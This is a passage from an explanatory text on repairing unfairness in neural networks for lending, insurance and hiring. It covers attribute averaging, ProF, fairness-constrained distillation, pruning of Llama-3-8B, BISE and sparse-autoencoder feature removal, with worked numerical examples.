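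Lindholm and colleagues reduce this requirement with a network that uses the ordinary inputs to predict a separate price for each group, and predicts the attribute where it is missing. On synthetic data, the network was about as accurate as an ordinary one when the attribute was known for every customer, and much more accurate when it was known for only some. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses cases where the insurer has only a version of the attribute that was altered to protect privacy.

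Lindholm and colleagues also note that their definition takes the statistical model as given. If a small group has too little data for an accurate fit, averaging won't correct the resulting errors. Like swapping the attribute, averaging relies on the network's predictions for people with unrealistic combinations of characteristics.

Another kind of repair changes the network's weights so that altering the attribute can't flip a decision. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, ProF, in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. For each case to be repaired, ProF calculates a range for each unit that is certain to contain the unit's value, whatever the attribute's value. If a unit's value is 2 plus 0.4 times sex, coded 0 or 1, its range is 2 to 2.4. ProF adjusts the earlier layers to narrow these ranges, then solves for changes to the last layer that keep all the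 possible outputs on the same side of the cut-off.

The guarantee covers only the repaired cases. On the full datasets, ProF still improved fairness by 96% on average, compared with 71% for the best earlier method. A lender that only wants to stop sex from changing a decision can do so for every applicant by averaging the outputs, without altering any weights. ProF is more useful when the lender also wants the same decision for people who differ slightly in other ways, such as being a few years apart in age. Neither method stops the network from using a proxy.

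### Adding a fairness constraint to the student

If a lender wants to reduce the gap itself, it can make the gap part of the objective when fitting a student:

$$\min_g\ E\big[(f-g)^2\big]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(g)+\eta\,\big(E[g\mid A=1]-E[g\mid A=-1]\big)^2.$$

An auditor uses the first two terms for ordinary distillation. The third penalises the difference between the groups' average scores, and η sets how much fidelity the lender will give up to reduce that difference. For the network *Z* + 0.3*A*, if the student can use only postcode and we ignore the size penalty, the student's coefficient is 1.24/(1 + 2.56η).

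| η | Student | Gap between group averages | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24*Z* | 1.98 | 97.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.99*Z* | 1.58 | 93.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.54*Z* | 0.87 | 67.1% |
| 1 | 0.35*Z* | 0.56 | 47.3% |

The penalty shrinks the gap in scores only by squeezing everyone's scores closer together, so all four student models rank applicants in the same order. If the lender approves the top half, it approves the same people whichever student model it uses. A lender that cares about approvals has to penalise the gap in approval rates instead, which are harder to optimise because they change in jumps.

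A student that also has group as an input can change the order. The most faithful student with no gap is *Z* − 0.8*A*, which explains only 23% of the variance in the network's scores. It also scores people in group 1 1.6 points lower than people in group −1 with the same postcode, whereas the network's direct dependence was 0.6 points in the other direction. Halving the gap to 1.1 points gives *Z* − 0.25*A*, which explains 81% of the variance but still has a direct dependence of half a point against group 1. In this example, reducing the gap below 1.6 requires either weakening the effect of postcode or lowering people's scores for being in group 1.

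No cleverer student avoids the loss of fidelity. With two groups of equal size, reducing the gap in average scores from *G* to *G*′ requires a mean squared difference from the network of at least

$$\frac{(G-G')^2}{4},$$

because the cheapest way to do it is to move each group's average by half of the reduction. Removing the whole gap of 2.2 points costs at least 1.21, out of a total variance of 1.57.

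Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, object to imposing such constraints at all. They construct an insurance portfolio in which expected claims depend only on an ordinary characteristic, *X*₁. A second characteristic, *X*₂, affects how variable the claims are but not their average. Once both are known, the protected attribute has no effect on claims, so they regard *X*₁ as an uncontroversial price. But this price has a correlation of 0.1 with the attribute, and it fails demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Predictive parity requires people who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims whatever their group.

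They add that parity would treat insurers differently for no good reason, since a second company whose customers happened to show no correlation between *X*₁ and the attribute could use *X*₁ freely. They say the first company would have to charge everyone the same, but because *X*₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute, the company could instead charge 0.99*X*₁ − 0.11*X*₂, which is uncorrelated with the attribute and almost as accurate. Customers would then pay more or less because of *X*₂, which has no bearing on their expected claims, and this rather supports the objection.

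A lender shouldn't use a parity-constrained student as evidence about the network, because the constraint removes the gap that an auditor is looking for. Publishing such a student as an explanation of the network would be fairwashing. The lender needs an unconstrained student for the audit and a separate, constrained model for decisions. It must also check on new cases that the constraint still holds.

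### Removing units from the network

Pruning can also target the units that seem to cause the dependence. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tried this on the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Breaking Down Bias*. They asked the model for numerical advice, such as how much to offer someone for a used item, and included in each prompt a name that Americans strongly associate with Black or white people. The model's suggested offers were much higher for sellers with white-associated names.

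For each prompt, Ma and colleagues scored every unit by how much it contributed to the next layer. They then removed the units that ranked in the top 40% for Black-associated names but not in the top 35% for white-associated ones. They measured bias as the difference between the average answers for the two sets of names, divided by the standard deviation of the answers. They also tried removing attention heads, the components that move information between words.

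| Where the researchers looked for biased parts | Bias after removing units | Bias after removing attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same purchase prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Prompts about buying other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Pruning almost eliminated the bias on the prompt used to choose the units. When the researchers chose units from other kinds of prompt, pruning removed only 37% of the bias, and removing attention heads had almost no effect. Only 12% to 16% of the units they identified in another context were also identified for purchases. They conclude that the model has no general "bias neuron", and that the law should hold companies responsible when they deploy a model for a particular use, because the model's developer can't anticipate every context.

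The comparison probably exaggerates the role of context. To find units that mattered across contexts, Ma and colleagues kept only those that appeared for all nine other prompts. This left fewer units to remove, which may explain some of the weaker effect. The selection rule is also crude, because it removes a unit that ranks 37% from the top for both sets of names, even if the unit responds to them identically. They checked for damage only by counting how many answers were still plausible numbers. At least 98% were, but this doesn't show whether the model became worse at anything else.

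De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, had more success by learning which units to remove. Their method, BISE, leaves the network's weights unchanged and attaches a switch to each unit. A second, small classifier tries to predict the unwanted attribute *b* from the network's internal features. Training sets the switches to minimise

$$J=L_r+\gamma\,I(\hat b,b),$$

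where *L*ᵣ is the error on the main task and *I*(*b̂*, *b*) measures how much the small classifier's guesses reveal about the attribute. The error term gives more weight to rare cases that break the usual pattern. If 99% of training cases follow the pattern and there are two categories, each exception counts 99 times as much as an ordinary case.

BISE was tested on networks that had learned to rely on misleading patterns. One of these networks classified online comments as toxic or not. When the comments were grouped by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned a sensitive topic, the network's accuracy on its worst group was 59.6%. BISE raised this to 80.4% without retraining any weights, the same accuracy as a well-known method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. But the 80.4% result used a separate validation set to choose the best version. Without this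 step, accuracy was 67.9%.

BISE worked even without gender labels on photographs of celebrities, where the network used a person's apparent gender to guess hair colour. Instead of the labels, it used the mistakes of a briefly trained network, on the theory that networks learn misleading patterns first. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, or to 85.1% without choosing the best version, though these figures come from the three best runs.

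The network may not always contain a less biased part. In one set of image tests by De Moura Matos and colleagues, BISE improved accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points when 95% or 98% of the training images followed a misleading pattern. When 99% or 99.5% did, it improved accuracy only after they retrained the remaining weights.

An experiment on handwritten digits with misleading background colours helps to explain why BISE works. Accuracy was 91.9% without the extra weight on exceptions or the penalty on information about the colour. Adding only the extra weight raised it to 96.0%, while adding only the penalty gave 91.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving rare cases more weight rather than from hiding the attribute. A lender would need enough of these cases, such as members of a disadvantaged group who repaid large loans, to train the switches.

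These experiments measure accuracy, so they don't show what BISE would do to a gap in approval rates. The remaining network isn't easy to read either. In the comment classifier, BISE removed only about a quarter of the units in the layers it pruned.

### Removing internal features

A sparse autoencoder gives an auditor parts to remove that are easier to recognise than single units. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method that uses these parts to correct a classifier. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labelled by profession. In their training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could do well by detecting gender instead of profession.

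SHIFT finds the autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's output. A person looks at the text that activates each feature and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task, keeping those for academic vocabulary and removing those for pronouns or women's names. Removing the irrelevant features made the classifier much better at identifying professions in a balanced set of biographies, and much less able to distinguish men from women. The method didn't need balanced training data, but it did need someone who could recognise which features were about gender.

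That judgement is also the weak point, because a feature for "works in paediatrics" may be both legitimate evidence that someone is a nurse and a proxy for gender, and looking at examples can't settle which matters more. An insurer faces the same choice about part-time work.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied a related idea to language models that screen job applicants. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details about the employer, the models favoured Black and female candidates despite the instructions. The researchers found directions in the models' activations that tracked race and gender, and set each applicant's position along them to a neutral value. This reduced the differences between groups much more reliably than the instructions did.

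If *v* is such a direction, scaled to length 1, and *c* is the neutral value, the edit replaces the activations *h* with

$$h'=h-(v^{\top}h)\,v+c\,v.$$

For example, if *h* = (3, 4), *v* = (1, 0) and *c* = 1, the result is (1, 4). Setting the first value to 0 instead would also remove the information, but it could shift everyone's score. If a feature averages 2 and adds half its value to the score, zeroing it lowers the average score by 1 point, which matters when the cut-off for approval is fixed.

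The choice of direction determines what kind of dependence the edit removes. Suppose a network has one internal feature for *Z* and one for *A*, and computes the score as *Z* + 0.3*A*. If the lender neutralises only the feature for *A*, the score becomes *Z*, the same as averaging group out, and the gap of 1.6 points remains. The lender could instead neutralise the direction along which the two groups' average activations differ, which is a common way to locate an attribute. That direction includes some of *Z*, because the groups differ in postcode too. The score then becomes 0.46*Z* − 0.37*A*, which has no gap but counts membership of group 1 against people directly. A lender that aimed only to "remove race" could get either result.

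The hiring and purchase experiments also found bias in opposite directions, although they used different models. A correction that added points for one group would reduce bias in one setting and increase it in the other. Neutralising a feature avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which group the model favours, but it may still not work for every use. Ma and colleagues describe other researchers who reduced several kinds of social bias, with little loss of ability, by adjusting autoencoder features, but they also cite this work as support for tailoring corrections to each domain.
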